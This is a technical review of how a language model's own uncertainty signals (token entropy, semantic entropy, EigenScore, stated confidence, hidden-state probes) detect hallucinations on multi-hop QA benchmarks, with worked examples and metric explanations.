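# Using a language model's own uncertainty to detect likely hallucinations in multi-hop question answering

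## What is a multi-hop question, and how is a hallucination detector scored?

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text, and its prose stays fluent whether or not its facts are right. Researchers call a fluent answer a hallucination when it is false or when the documents supplied to the model do not support it. Multi-hop questions, which require chaining two or more facts, are prone to hallucination because a mistake about one fact undermines whatever depends on it. One family of remedies uses only the model's own uncertainty. A researcher computes a number, the uncertainty signal, from the model's probabilities, its internal activations, how much its answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly, or the confidence it states. That number should rise when the model is likely to be wrong. A high value can warn the reader or trigger a search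 for evidence before the model answers.

The 2WikiMultihopQA dataset, presented in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen et al., 2020), includes the question "Why did the founder of Versus die?" Answering it takes two hops. The first is to find who founded Versus, a fashion line of the house of Versace, and the answer is Gianni Versace. The second is to find why he died, and the answer is that a gunman shot him. Gianni Versace, whom the question doesn't name, is the bridge entity because he is the answer to the first hop and is needed to ask the second.

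The Wikipedia paragraph on Versus names Gianni's sister Donatella in the same sentence, so a model could easily mistake her for the founder. It might then write that Donatella Versace founded Versus, that she is still alive, and that the founder of Versus has therefore not died. The second claim is true and the conclusion follows from the two claims before it, but the answer is wrong because the first claim is false.

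Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022) note in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation* that some researchers use "hop" to mean a move between documents, while others mean a move between sections of one document. They define a question as multi-hop if at least two separate pieces of context together entail the answer, and each step through those pieces in order is a hop. This definition includes comparison questions, such as whether Argentina or Brazil has won more football World Cups, where neither fact is needed to find the other and there is no bridge entity.

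### Three datasets and their shortcuts

Longer chains should be harder. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, assume that a model gets each hop right with probability *p*, independently of the others, so it completes a chain of *k* hops with probability at most *p* to the power *k*. At *p* = 0.9, that limit is 81% for two hops and 66% for four. But if a model can guess the last hop without the earlier ones, its success rate does not fall with *k*. Such shortcuts affect all three datasets that researchers mostly use to test uncertainty signals, though not equally.

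Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) built *HotpotQA* by asking crowdworkers to write questions about pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. In most pairs, one article links to the other, and the subject of the linked article is the bridge entity, as Thom Yorke is in "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" The remaining pairs are used for comparison questions. The dataset has 112,779 questions, each designed to require two hops. In one version of the test, the model receives the two relevant paragraphs and eight distractors, which resemble the question but do not help answer it. In the other, the model must search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles.

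Those distractors are often too weak. One HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a certain Congolese reserve protects. Only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can find the name without learning what lives in the reserve. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a model that read each paragraph in isolation and so could not combine two. It scored 67 F1, close to the best systems of the time. (F1 measures word overlap with the reference answer. On the 100-point scale most papers use, "President Barack Obama" scores 80 against "Barack Obama".) Min and colleagues also checked 100 bridge questions by hand and found that only 27 needed both hops. In 35 the distractors were too weak, in 26 the question contained more detail than necessary, and 8 were single-hop questions.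 Yang and colleagues had judged 92% of their development questions to be multi-hop. Their count probably measures how a question is put together, while the later one measures whether a reader given those paragraphs has to work through both parts.

Ho and colleagues built the questions in 2WikiMultihopQA by filling templates with facts from Wikidata, a structured database that stores entries such as "Versus, founder, Gianni Versace", and paired them with Wikipedia text. The dataset has 192,606 questions, each with two or four hops. The Versus question is compositional. Comparison questions compare two things, while bridge-comparison questions first require finding a bridge entity for each side, such as the directors of two films, and then comparing those. Inference questions, as *ConRAG* (2026) explains, use a logical rule to combine two relations into one. For example, "father of the father"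 becomes "paternal grandfather", which no longer mentions the person in between. This dataset also has shortcuts. Trivedi and colleagues found that a model that never saw the question could pick out the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 92.

MuSiQue is the dataset most deliberately designed to prevent shortcuts. Trivedi and colleagues started with single-hop questions from five existing datasets and joined two when the answer to one was a named entity mentioned in the other. They then hid that entity and discarded the pair if trained models could still answer the second question. Crowdworkers turned the remaining chains into about 25,000 questions of two to four hops. For example, answering "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" requires finding that he died in Belfast, that Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and that Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling. Each question comes with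 20 paragraphs. Their single-paragraph model scored 64.8 F1 on HotpotQA, 60.1 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 32.0 on MuSiQue. On a version of MuSiQue built without the filter, it scored 59.2.

None of this filtering prevents a large model from remembering the answer. *GRASP* (2026) says HotpotQA is increasingly seen as nearly solved, partly because it draws on widely circulated Wikipedia facts. A model may not even need to recall the chain of facts. If a question's subject and answer often appear together in training text, the model can get from one to the other without the bridge entity, as *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) notes. *Hi-Q* (2026) reports that, without documents, GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, matched the reference answer exactly on 29.4% of HotpotQA questions, 23.1% of 2WikiMultihopQA and 13.1% of MuSiQue, while GPT-5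 reached 25.0% on MuSiQue. To rule out recall, *REALHOP* (2026) rebuilds MuSiQue items around newly coined names that no model can have memorised.

Shortcuts matter for uncertainty signals as well as for accuracy. A model may be unable to identify the founder of Versus but still answer correctly because "Versace" often appeared near "shot" in its training text. If a signal detects the model's real uncertainty about the founder, the scoring will still count it as a false alarm because the final answer is correct.

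### How a model writes out a chain

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After "The founder of Versus was", it might give "Gianni" 0.55 and "Donatella" 0.35 and spread the remaining 0.10 over all the other tokens (these numbers are invented). The software picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. If it picks "Donatella", the next token is almost certainly "Versace", and what follows will be about her.

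Models do better on multi-hop questions when they write out intermediate facts before the answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. In *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023) prompt a model to do this on 2WikiMultihopQA by showing it eight worked examples. A typical example states who directed a film, then when that director died, then the answer. Each of these sentences is a reasoning step, so researchers can measure uncertainty about one hop separately from the rest.

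Without retrieval, the model has only its parametric knowledge, meaning what it can recall from training. Retrieval adds a search program that takes a query and returns passages from a collection such as Wikipedia. Jiang and colleagues put these passages before the question, so they influence the probability of every token the model then writes. A single search often misses passages needed for a multi-hop question because the question does not name the bridge entity. In the reserve question, for example, Min and colleagues' search missed the paragraph on bonobos because the question does not contain the word "bonobo". Retrieving all the necessary passages does not guarantee a correct answer either. In the error analysis of *PRISM* (2025), a retrieval system built on language models, the system had retrieved all the evidence it needed for about a third of its wrong answers on 2WikiMultihopQA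 and 53% of those on MuSiQue.

### False, or unsupported?

Researchers who study hallucination label answers in two ways. Some check the answer against the dataset's reference answer, as a proxy for the truth. Others check it against the documents the model received. Results under one labeling method do not necessarily apply to the other.

The Versus question shows how a label for whether an answer is true can differ from a label for whether the documents support it. Suppose the search returns the paragraph on Versus, which names Gianni, but not his biography. The model answers from memory that a gunman shot him, which is true but not supported by the documents. Now suppose the search returns a web page that wrongly credits Donatella with founding Versus and mentions that she is alive. If the model answers that the founder has not died, the documents support its answer, but the answer is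 false.

True but unsupported answers are common. When GPT-5 rewrites search queries in *Hi-Q*'s experiments, it often supplies bridge entities that no search has returned. One version of MuSiQue penalises this. Trivedi and colleagues paired each question with a copy whose paragraphs lack the answer to one hop, and the correct response to the copy is that the paragraphs are insufficient. A model that fills in the missing hop from memory gets no credit, even if its final answer is true.

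Another weakness of labels based on reference answers is that a program usually assigns them by matching strings. If the reference is "shot" and the model writes "murder", the program records an error. Min and colleagues also found wrong or ambiguous reference answers in 4 of the 100 HotpotQA bridge questions they examined. Some of a detector's apparent errors are therefore due to wrong labels.

### Scoring a detector

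A hallucination detector gives each answer an uncertainty score, and these scores can be judged in two ways. The first is whether wrong answers get higher scores than right ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

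The other is whether the numbers mean what they appear to mean. A detector is calibrated if, among answers to which it gives 80% confidence, 80% are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

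ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

This example uses ten answers, five right and five wrong, and three hypothetical detectors that each assign a confidence to every answer. Uncertainty is one minus confidence.

| | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in five answers, of which 4 are right | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
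| Confidence in the other five, of which 1 is right | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.445 | 0 |

There are 25 ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. Detector A ranks 16 pairs correctly, ties on 8 and gets 1 backwards, so its AUROC is (16 + 4) ÷ 25 = 0.80. Detector B ranks the answers in the same order, so its AUROC is also 0.80, but its confidence is far too high. The gaps between its confidence and its accuracy are 0.19 and 0.70, an average of 0.445. A rule to search for documents whenever confidence drops below 50% would trigger five searches with detector A and none with detector B, although B would be just as useful with a threshold of 95%. Detector C has no calibration error but cannot tell the answers apart.

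Plain accuracy, the share of answers that a detector correctly classifies as right or wrong, is a poor substitute for either measure when most answers are right or most are wrong. In *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, 500 MuSiQue questions without giving it documents. It got 10.6% right, so flagging every answer as wrong would be 89.4% accurate. They also tested published methods. DRAGIN, which uses token probabilities to decide when to search, had an accuracy of 0.89, about the same as flagging every answer. A version of Rowen, which compares answers across languages, had an accuracy of 0.11, about the same as flagging none. Their AUROCs were 0.49 and 0.50, so neither ranked answers better than chance. A simple score based on token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability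 over possible next tokens, also had an accuracy of 0.89, but its AUROC was 0.67.

AUROC does not depend on how many answers are wrong, which makes it the better basis for comparison here, but for the same reason it does not show how many alarms will be false. With a threshold of 50%, detector A catches 80% of wrong answers and also flags 20% of right ones. On 1,000 questions like the MuSiQue ones above, it would flag about 715 wrong answers and 21 right ones, so 97% of its alarms would be justified. If the model erred on only 5% of questions, the same detector would flag 40 wrong answers and 190 right ones, so about 83% of its alarms would be false even though its AUROC had not changed.

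## Which signs of uncertainty can be read from a model's output?

Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared 27 general-purpose uncertainty measures, including the token entropy that scored 0.67 on MuSiQue. Some need the network's internal activations, which the next section covers, and the others need only the model's output. The formulas below use natural logarithms, so entropies are in nats.

### Scores from token probabilities

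At each position, the model gave the token it wrote, sᵢ, a probability p(sᵢ) that depends on the question and on the tokens before it. The product of these is the probability of the whole answer, and its negative logarithm is the simplest uncertainty score:

−ln p(answer) = −Σ ln p(sᵢ)

The score is zero if the model was certain of every token. It rises with length, because each token adds to the sum. A name made of six tokens with probability 0.9 each scores 0.63, while a one-token name with probability 0.9 scores 0.11, although the model was equally sure at every point. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging over the N tokens before taking the exponential:

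perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(sᵢ))

A perplexity of 1 means certainty, and a perplexity of 2 means that the typical token had a probability of one half. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that averaging over tokens amounts to assuming that longer answers are no more uncertain than short ones, which is only sometimes true.

Averaging can also hide a doubtful hop. Suppose the model is asked who founded Versus and answers "Gianni Versace", with probability 0.55 for "Gianni" and 0.99 for "Versace". The perplexity is 1.36, but it falls to 1.07 if the same two tokens appear in a ten-token sentence whose other tokens all have probability 0.99. The lowest token probability is 0.55 in both cases, so some researchers use it as the score instead, but then one unusual preposition can determine the score.

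### Token entropy

The probability of the chosen token does not show what the alternatives were. Token entropy uses the whole distribution, summing over every token v in the vocabulary:

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

Suppose that after "The founder of Versus died because he was" the model gives "shot" a probability of 0.7, "murdered" 0.2 and "ill" 0.1. The entropy is the sum of 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, or about 0.80 nats. It would be 0 if one token had all the probability, and 1.10 if the three were equally likely. Much of the 0.80 comes from the split between "shot" and "murdered", which doesn't reflect ignorance because both are right. Counting them as one outcome with probability 0.9 would lower the entropy to 0.33.

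A researcher can score an answer by the mean or the maximum of its token entropies. Neither is clearly better on multi-hop questions. In Moskvoretskii and colleagues' tests with Llama 3.1 8B, the mean had the higher AUROC on 2WikiMultihopQA (0.68 against 0.62) and the maximum had the higher AUROC on MuSiQue (0.67 against 0.64). The model got so few MuSiQue questions right that the gap there may be due to chance.

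Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, use both the mean and the maximum token entropy of an answer. They pool the token entropies of answers already labelled correct, then find the share of pooled values at or below the new answer's mean and the share at or below its maximum. The score is the square root of the product of the two shares. Across ten models and eight question-answering datasets, it did better than other scores from a single generation and was statistically indistinguishable from methods that generate several answers. The eight datasets did not include the multi-hop datasets HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue.

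An even simpler score looks at one position only. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, skip any punctuation or opening label such as "Answer:", take the 100 most likely tokens at the first position with real content, rescale their probabilities to sum to 1, and compute

first-token confidence = 1 − H ÷ ln 100

This is 1 if a single token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. The distribution of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gives 0.83. The idea is that a short factual answer begins with the name, so the model's uncertainty between Gianni and Donatella should already be visible at the start of the answer, unless the model puts the surname first.

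Another approach is to keep every token but give unimportant ones less weight. Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, call theirs SAR. One of their examples is the answer "density of an object", in which the word "of" contributes most of the uncertainty and almost none of the meaning. They delete each token in turn and use a separate model to measure how similar the shortened text is to the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. A token's relevance is one minus that similarity. After dividing by the total so that the relevances sum to 1, they compute

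token-level SAR = −Σ relevance(sᵢ) × ln p(sᵢ)

They weight the negative log-probability of each token written, although they call it token entropy. Suppose "of" has probability 0.3 and the other three tokens each have probability 0.9. With equal weights the score is 0.38, but it drops to 0.16 if "of" has a relevance of 0.05.

### Agreement among sampled answers

When a model samples its tokens randomly, it can give different answers to the same question. For example, ten answers to "Why did the founder of Versus die?" might be five "shot", three "murdered" and two "heart attack".

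Lexical similarity is the average overlap in wording between all pairs of answers, and a low value indicates uncertainty. Kuhn and colleagues measure overlap with Rouge-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Of the 45 pairs here, 14 contain identical answers and the rest share no words, so the average is 0.31.

Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, propose a score that roughly counts the different meanings among the answers. They put the similarity of every pair, from 0 to 1, into a matrix W. D is a diagonal matrix that holds the row sums of W. From these they form the normalised graph Laplacian, a standard tool for finding clusters in a network, and add up its small eigenvalues λ as follows:

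L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

score = Σ max(0, 1 − λₖ)

If similarity is always 0 or 1 and the answers fall into clean groups, the score equals the number of groups. The ten answers score 3 when compared by wording, and 2 if "shot" and "murdered" count as the same. The score improves on simple counting by allowing partial similarity. Lin and colleagues give the example of a question asking which city Zeus was patron of, where the answers "Olympia" and "Greece" are neither the same nor wholly different. Two answers with a similarity of 0.5 count as 1.33 meanings. When the groups are clean, however, the score ignores their sizes, so a nine-to-one split gets the same uncertainty score as a five-to-five split.

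### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy to stop differences in wording from counting as uncertainty. They sample several answers, group those that mean the same, and compute the entropy over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c), where p(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c

Two answers go in the same group if each entails the other when read as an answer to the question. A small classifier trained to recognise entailment checks this.

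In the simplest version, p(c) is the share of samples in group c. If each distinct string is its own group, the ten answers have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the entropy is 1.03 nats. Putting "shot" and "murdered" in one group changes the shares to 0.8 and 0.2 and lowers the entropy to 0.50 nats. The result depends heavily on the grouping. A strict judge of entailment would keep those two answers apart, because someone can be murdered without being shot, and the entropy would stay at 1.03 nats.

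*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) found that this counting version works about as well as one that weights answers by their probabilities. Published scores are not always comparable, because the 2023 paper estimated the entropy as the plain average of −ln p(c) over the groups, while the 2024 paper weights each group by its probability. For two groups with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the 2023 formula gives 0.92 and the 2024 formula gives 0.50.

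### Stated confidence

The most direct method is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct. Gabriel and Wang show the model the question and its own answer, and request this probability as a whole number from 0 to 100. The model generates the number as text in response to the prompt, so the number need not match the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer.

A related method, P(True), is to ask the model whether the answer is true or false and measure the probability it gives to the token for "true". In Farquhar and colleagues' version, the prompt first gives several sampled answers and up to 20 solved examples of the task.

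### Cost and access

| Signal | Needs from the model | Generations per question | Other computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, perplexity | Probability of each token written | 1 | None |
| Mean or maximum token entropy | Probabilities of the alternatives too, or at least the likeliest ones | 1 | None |
| First-token confidence | The same, at one position | 1 | None |
| Token-level SAR | Probability of each token written | 1 | One similarity comparison per token |
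| Lexical similarity | Text only | About 10 | Word overlap for each pair |
| Graph-Laplacian score | Text only | About 10 | Similarity for each pair, usually from an entailment classifier |
| Semantic entropy | Text, plus answer probabilities in the weighted version | About 10 | Entailment classifier for grouping |
| Stated confidence | Text only | 1, plus a short follow-up | None |

Generating the extra answers usually takes most of the compute. Kuhn and colleagues used an entailment classifier with 1.5 billion parameters, and comparing two answers with it took less time than generating one token with their largest model.

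Access to token probabilities depends on the provider. *LM-Polygraph* (2023) reported that models offered as web services usually did not reveal the full token distribution, which left only the text-based methods. Some services now return the most likely tokens with their probabilities, and Villani and colleagues computed their score for four OpenAI models that way. For services that return no probabilities, Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, mention the workaround of having a separate open model score the text. As they note, the result is the second model's uncertainty about the answer. It may be high where the first model's uncertainty is low, or the reverse.

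### Is sampling worth the cost?

Early results for semantic entropy were strong. In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues tested it with OPT-30B, an early open model, and reported an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.77 on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage. Counting the distinct meanings gave 0.79 and 0.66. Farquhar and colleagues later tested 30 combinations of models and tasks, and semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning and 0.698 for P(True). They used Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but did not test on any of the three multi-hop datasets.

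Other groups have mostly reported weaker results for semantic entropy. Duan and colleagues tested four chat models on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions, with five samples per question. Semantic entropy averaged 0.653, compared with 0.675 for plain sequence entropy, which is −ln p(answer) averaged over the samples. In *LM-Polygraph*, the two scored about the same on question answering, summarisation and translation. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tried 27 measures, including semantic entropy, and selected five for their main comparison based on answer accuracy or AUROC. Semantic entropy was not among the five. *BEACON* (2026) reports the lowest figure for semantic entropy, an AUROC of 0.595. This result deserves less weight because it comes from the paper's own benchmark, where semantic entropy was a baseline for a competing detector.

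Duan and colleagues' results also show where their own gains came from. Weighting tokens by relevance raised the average only from 0.675 to 0.678. A sentence-level version of SAR, which lowers an answer's uncertainty when other probable samples resemble it, reached 0.727. Its formula for each sampled answer a is

−ln [p(a) + (1/t) Σ similarity(a, b) × p(b)]

where b runs over the other samples and t is a constant that sets how much agreement counts. The score for the question is the average over all samples. Combining this with the token weights gave 0.724, so nearly all of the improvement came from comparing answers and almost none from discounting words like "of".

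Gabriel and Wang tested whether sampling several answers is necessary. They had Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B answer 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from PopQA, another set of factual questions, without documents. A larger Qwen model judged whether each answer was correct. For the agreement-based methods, they sampled ten more answers to each question and measured the share that matched the model's main answer, either as a string or in meaning.

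| AUROC, average of three models | PopQA | TriviaQA | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 0.875 | 0.764 | 0.820 |
| Share of samples with the same meaning | 0.839 | 0.748 | 0.793 |
| Share of samples with the same wording | 0.834 | 0.748 | 0.791 |
| Stated confidence | 0.705 | 0.695 | 0.700 |

First-token confidence beat agreement in meaning across sampled answers by a statistically significant margin in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so Gabriel and Wang describe it as matching the sampling method. It needs one generation instead of eleven. Adding agreement in meaning to first-token confidence raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average, which suggests that the two mostly measure the same uncertainty. The AUROC of stated confidence varied most between models. On TriviaQA, it was the highest of any signal for Qwen (0.774) and the lowest for Llama (0.614).

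The study did not test semantic entropy itself, only the share of samples that agree with the main answer, and it included no multi-hop dataset. In a written-out chain, the first token often repeats a word from the question, and by the time the model begins its final answer, it has already settled on a bridge entity. If it has written that Donatella founded Versus, the first token of its answer may show no uncertainty. The nearest evidence on multi-hop questions is from Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who did not test first-token confidence. They found that the better of mean and maximum token entropy was at least as good as both lexical similarity and the graph-Laplacian score on all three datasets, with AUROCs of 0.68 against 0.63 on 2WikiMultihopQA, 0.70 against 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.67 against 0.62 on MuSiQue.

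Answer length probably explains some of the disagreement about semantic entropy. Gabriel and Wang told their models to use as few words as possible, and grouping answers by meaning instead of exact wording led to an improvement of only 0.002. Farquhar and colleagues asked for full sentences, which the model can phrase in many ways, and found a large benefit. A reasoning step is also a sentence, so grouping by meaning could matter more there than for a short final answer. But grouping gets harder as text gets longer. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of their classifier's judgments by hand and found it right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Duan and colleagues examined answers that averaged more than 20 tokens and considered about 37% of the entailment judgments undesirable.

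### High scores without ignorance, low scores without knowledge

All these signals depend on how widely the model's probability is spread, and it can spread for reasons other than missing knowledge, such as differences in wording. These differences affect token probabilities and lexical similarity most. A rare name can also spread the probability, even if the model has learned it, because the name may consist of many tokens, some of which more often continue as part of a more common name. Grouping answers by meaning removes part of this problem but introduces other errors. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when a television service launched, to which the model sometimes gave the year 1998 and sometimes the exact date, 1 October 1998. Their method put these answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged a correct answer.

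Some questions have more than one right answer. Lin and colleagues give the example of asking, in 2023, when the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl. Both 2017 and 2018 are defensible, because the game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season. A model that knows this may still split its answers between the two years, which would make semantic entropy high. Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the question itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which more information could remove. Detecting missing knowledge requires a measure of epistemic uncertainty, but *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) classes semantic entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues do not try to separate the two.

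Entropy can also cause errors because it describes the question rather than a particular answer. In the Versus example, the semantic entropy is 0.50 whether the model's final answer is "shot" or "heart attack". Lin and colleagues therefore distinguish uncertainty about a question from confidence in one answer, and they found that confidence better predicted whether that answer was correct. One measure of confidence is the share of samples that agree with the answer, which is 0.8 for "shot" and 0.2 for "heart attack".

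Low uncertainty scores are more dangerous, because a model can be confident in a wrong answer. Suppose a model has wrongly learned from its training text that Donatella Versace founded Versus, and gives "Donatella" a probability of 0.99. The token entropy is close to zero, all ten samples will probably agree, and the model's stated confidence may well be 95. If it had learned the correct name equally firmly, all of these numbers would be the same. None of the formulas uses information about who founded Versus, so no threshold can separate the two cases.

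Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that," Farquhar said in a University of Oxford news release (2024). Pesaranghader and Li recommend using expected calibration error to find confident mistakes. This measure can show that a model is overconfident on average, but it requires labelled answers and cannot identify which new answer is wrong.

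A model's mistakes may also become harder to detect after the first. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured semantic entropy on unsupported claims in long texts by four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Entropy was 28% to 34% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first in a run, although the later ones were nearly four times as common. These averages cover only unsupported claims, so they do not show how well entropy separates unsupported claims from supported ones. The task was not question answering, but a multi-hop chain also builds each step on the text before it, so entropy may fall after the first error there too.

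## Do the model's hidden states reveal more than its output?

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. At every token, each layer updates a long vector of numbers called the hidden state, and the last layer's vector determines the probabilities of the next token. The hidden states therefore contain at least as much information as those probabilities. Yao, Qi and colleagues (2024) argue in *SEAKR* that they are also a better guide to what the model knows, because choosing a single word discards information. Extracting that information is difficult. Researchers have compared hidden states across repeated answers, read predictions from earlier layers, and trained classifiers to recognise the internal activity that accompanies wrong answers. All of these methods require access to the hidden states, which outsiders have only if the developer releases the model's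 weights.

### Comparing hidden states across sampled answers

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, compare sampled answers without the entailment classifier that semantic entropy needs. They use the answers' hidden states, which should be similar for "shot" and "murdered", and call their measure EigenScore. Yao and colleagues use a version of it in SeaKR, a system that answers multi-hop questions one reasoning step at a time and searches Wikipedia when the score is high. For each step, SeaKR does the following:

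1. It gives the model the question and the reasoning so far, and samples 20 drafts of the next sentence.
2. From each draft, it takes the hidden state at the token that marks the end of the text, in the middle layer of the network. This token comes last, so its vector can reflect the whole question and the whole draft.
3. It computes the dot product of every pair of vectors and puts the results in a 20-by-20 table, the Gram matrix G.
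4. It adds a small constant α to the diagonal of G, which is called regularisation, and computes the determinant.

Chen and colleagues give the formula for K samples as

score = (1/K) ln det(G + αI) = (1/K) Σ ln λᵢ

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of G + αI, and α is 0.001. (They also centre each vector before computing G.) SeaKR's published scores are negative, so they must be logarithms too, since this determinant is always positive.

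A large determinant means disagreement because the determinant of a Gram matrix is the squared volume of the box that has the vectors as its edges. Two vectors of length 1 at right angles form a square with an area of 1, and the area shrinks to 0 as they turn towards each other. The determinant is 1 − c², where c is the cosine of the angle between them. With α = 0.001, the score is 0.00 for vectors at right angles, −0.83 for a cosine of 0.9, and −3.11 for identical vectors. Without α, the score for identical vectors would require the logarithm of zero. For 20 identical vectors of length 1, the score is −6.4. SeaKR searches whenever the score is above −6, so if it uses the same α, the drafts must agree almost completely for the model to continue without documents.

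Yao and colleagues describe how SeaKR handled the HotpotQA question "Who lived longer, Alejandro Jodorowsky or Philip Saville?" The model had already established Saville's dates and drafted a sentence giving Jodorowsky's birth date as 7 July 1929. The score was −4.4, so SeaKR searched. It had the model redraft the sentence with each of three retrieved passages and kept the passage that gave the lowest score. That passage, which the search engine had ranked second, contained the correct date, 17 February 1929. SeaKR uses the score again at the end to choose between an answer based on the reasoning steps and one based on all the retrieved passages.

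In 2024, with Llama 2 7B, SeaKR reached 36.0 F1 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 39.7 on HotpotQA. DRAGIN, which relies on token probabilities, reached 30.0 and 34.2, and the same model without search reached 22.3 and 27.5. But the hidden states account for little of SeaKR's lead. When Yao and colleagues replaced the hidden-state score with entropy computed from token probabilities, on samples of 500 questions, F1 fell only from 37.8 to 36.0 on 2WikiMultihopQA and from 38.1 to 37.5 on HotpotQA. Searching at every step gave 35.7 and 37.6. Differences this small could be due to chance. SeaKR also scored weakly on multi-hop questions in an independent comparison by Moskvoretskii and colleagues.

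A more direct test of EigenScore is how often it ranks wrong answers above right ones, which AUROC measures. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, ran EigenScore and semantic entropy on the same answers by Qwen3.5-9B, a recent open model, with ten extra samples per question. When the model answered from memory, EigenScore had an average AUROC of 0.67 across MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, compared with 0.76 for semantic entropy. When the prompt included the datasets' own supporting passages, EigenScore did better, with 0.78 against 0.71. With passages from a real search engine, the two were about equal, at 0.64 and 0.63. Both were baselines for a competing detector, so the researchers had no obvious reason to favour either. Comparing hidden states instead of meanings removes the need for an entailment classifier, but it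 does not reliably find more errors.

Like other measures of agreement, EigenScore misses mistakes that the model repeats in every sample. Chen and colleagues try to reduce such errors by clipping the highest and lowest 0.2% of activations in the second-to-last layer, because they think extreme values make a model overconfident.

### Reading predictions from earlier layers

The model computes token probabilities by taking the dot product of the last layer's hidden state with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. A larger dot product means a more probable token. The logit lens does the same with an earlier layer's hidden state, after rescaling it as the model rescales the last one. This estimates what the model would have written if it had stopped at that layer. When asked who founded Versus, for example, the model might favour "Donatella" at a middle layer and "Gianni" at the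 last.

In *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) use the logit lens to compute a confidence score at each layer:

g = (w · z)² ÷ |z|²

Here z is the rescaled hidden state and w is the stored vector of the token that this layer ranks highest. The score rises as z aligns more closely with w. With Llama 3.2 1B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, correct answers tended to have higher scores than wrong ones. The difference was clearest at the last layer but also visible one and two layers earlier. The earlier layers therefore gave a weaker version of the same signal, rather than revealing uncertainty that was missing from the last layer.

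USteer, a method from Liu, Hou and colleagues, uses the score to change answers as the model writes them. At each token, it nudges the hidden states of a few late layers in the direction that raises the score fastest. The only multi-hop dataset they tested was StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions. Accuracy rose from 58.5% to 63.3% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 68.6% to 70.7% for Qwen2.5 3B, with almost no added running time. The test had 229 questions, so these gains amount to 11 and 5 more correct answers. It did not measure how well the score would flag wrong answers. Using USteer on factual chains is also risky, because the nudge strengthens whichever token the layer already favours. If that token is "Donatella", USteer makes the mistake more likely.

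### Classifiers trained to predict correctness

The most successful approach requires labelled examples. A researcher has the model answer many questions whose correct answers are known, records its hidden states, and trains a small classifier, often called a probe, to predict which of the model's answers are right. This doesn't change the language model. The probe uses only hidden states computed while producing the answer, so the model doesn't have to generate extra samples.

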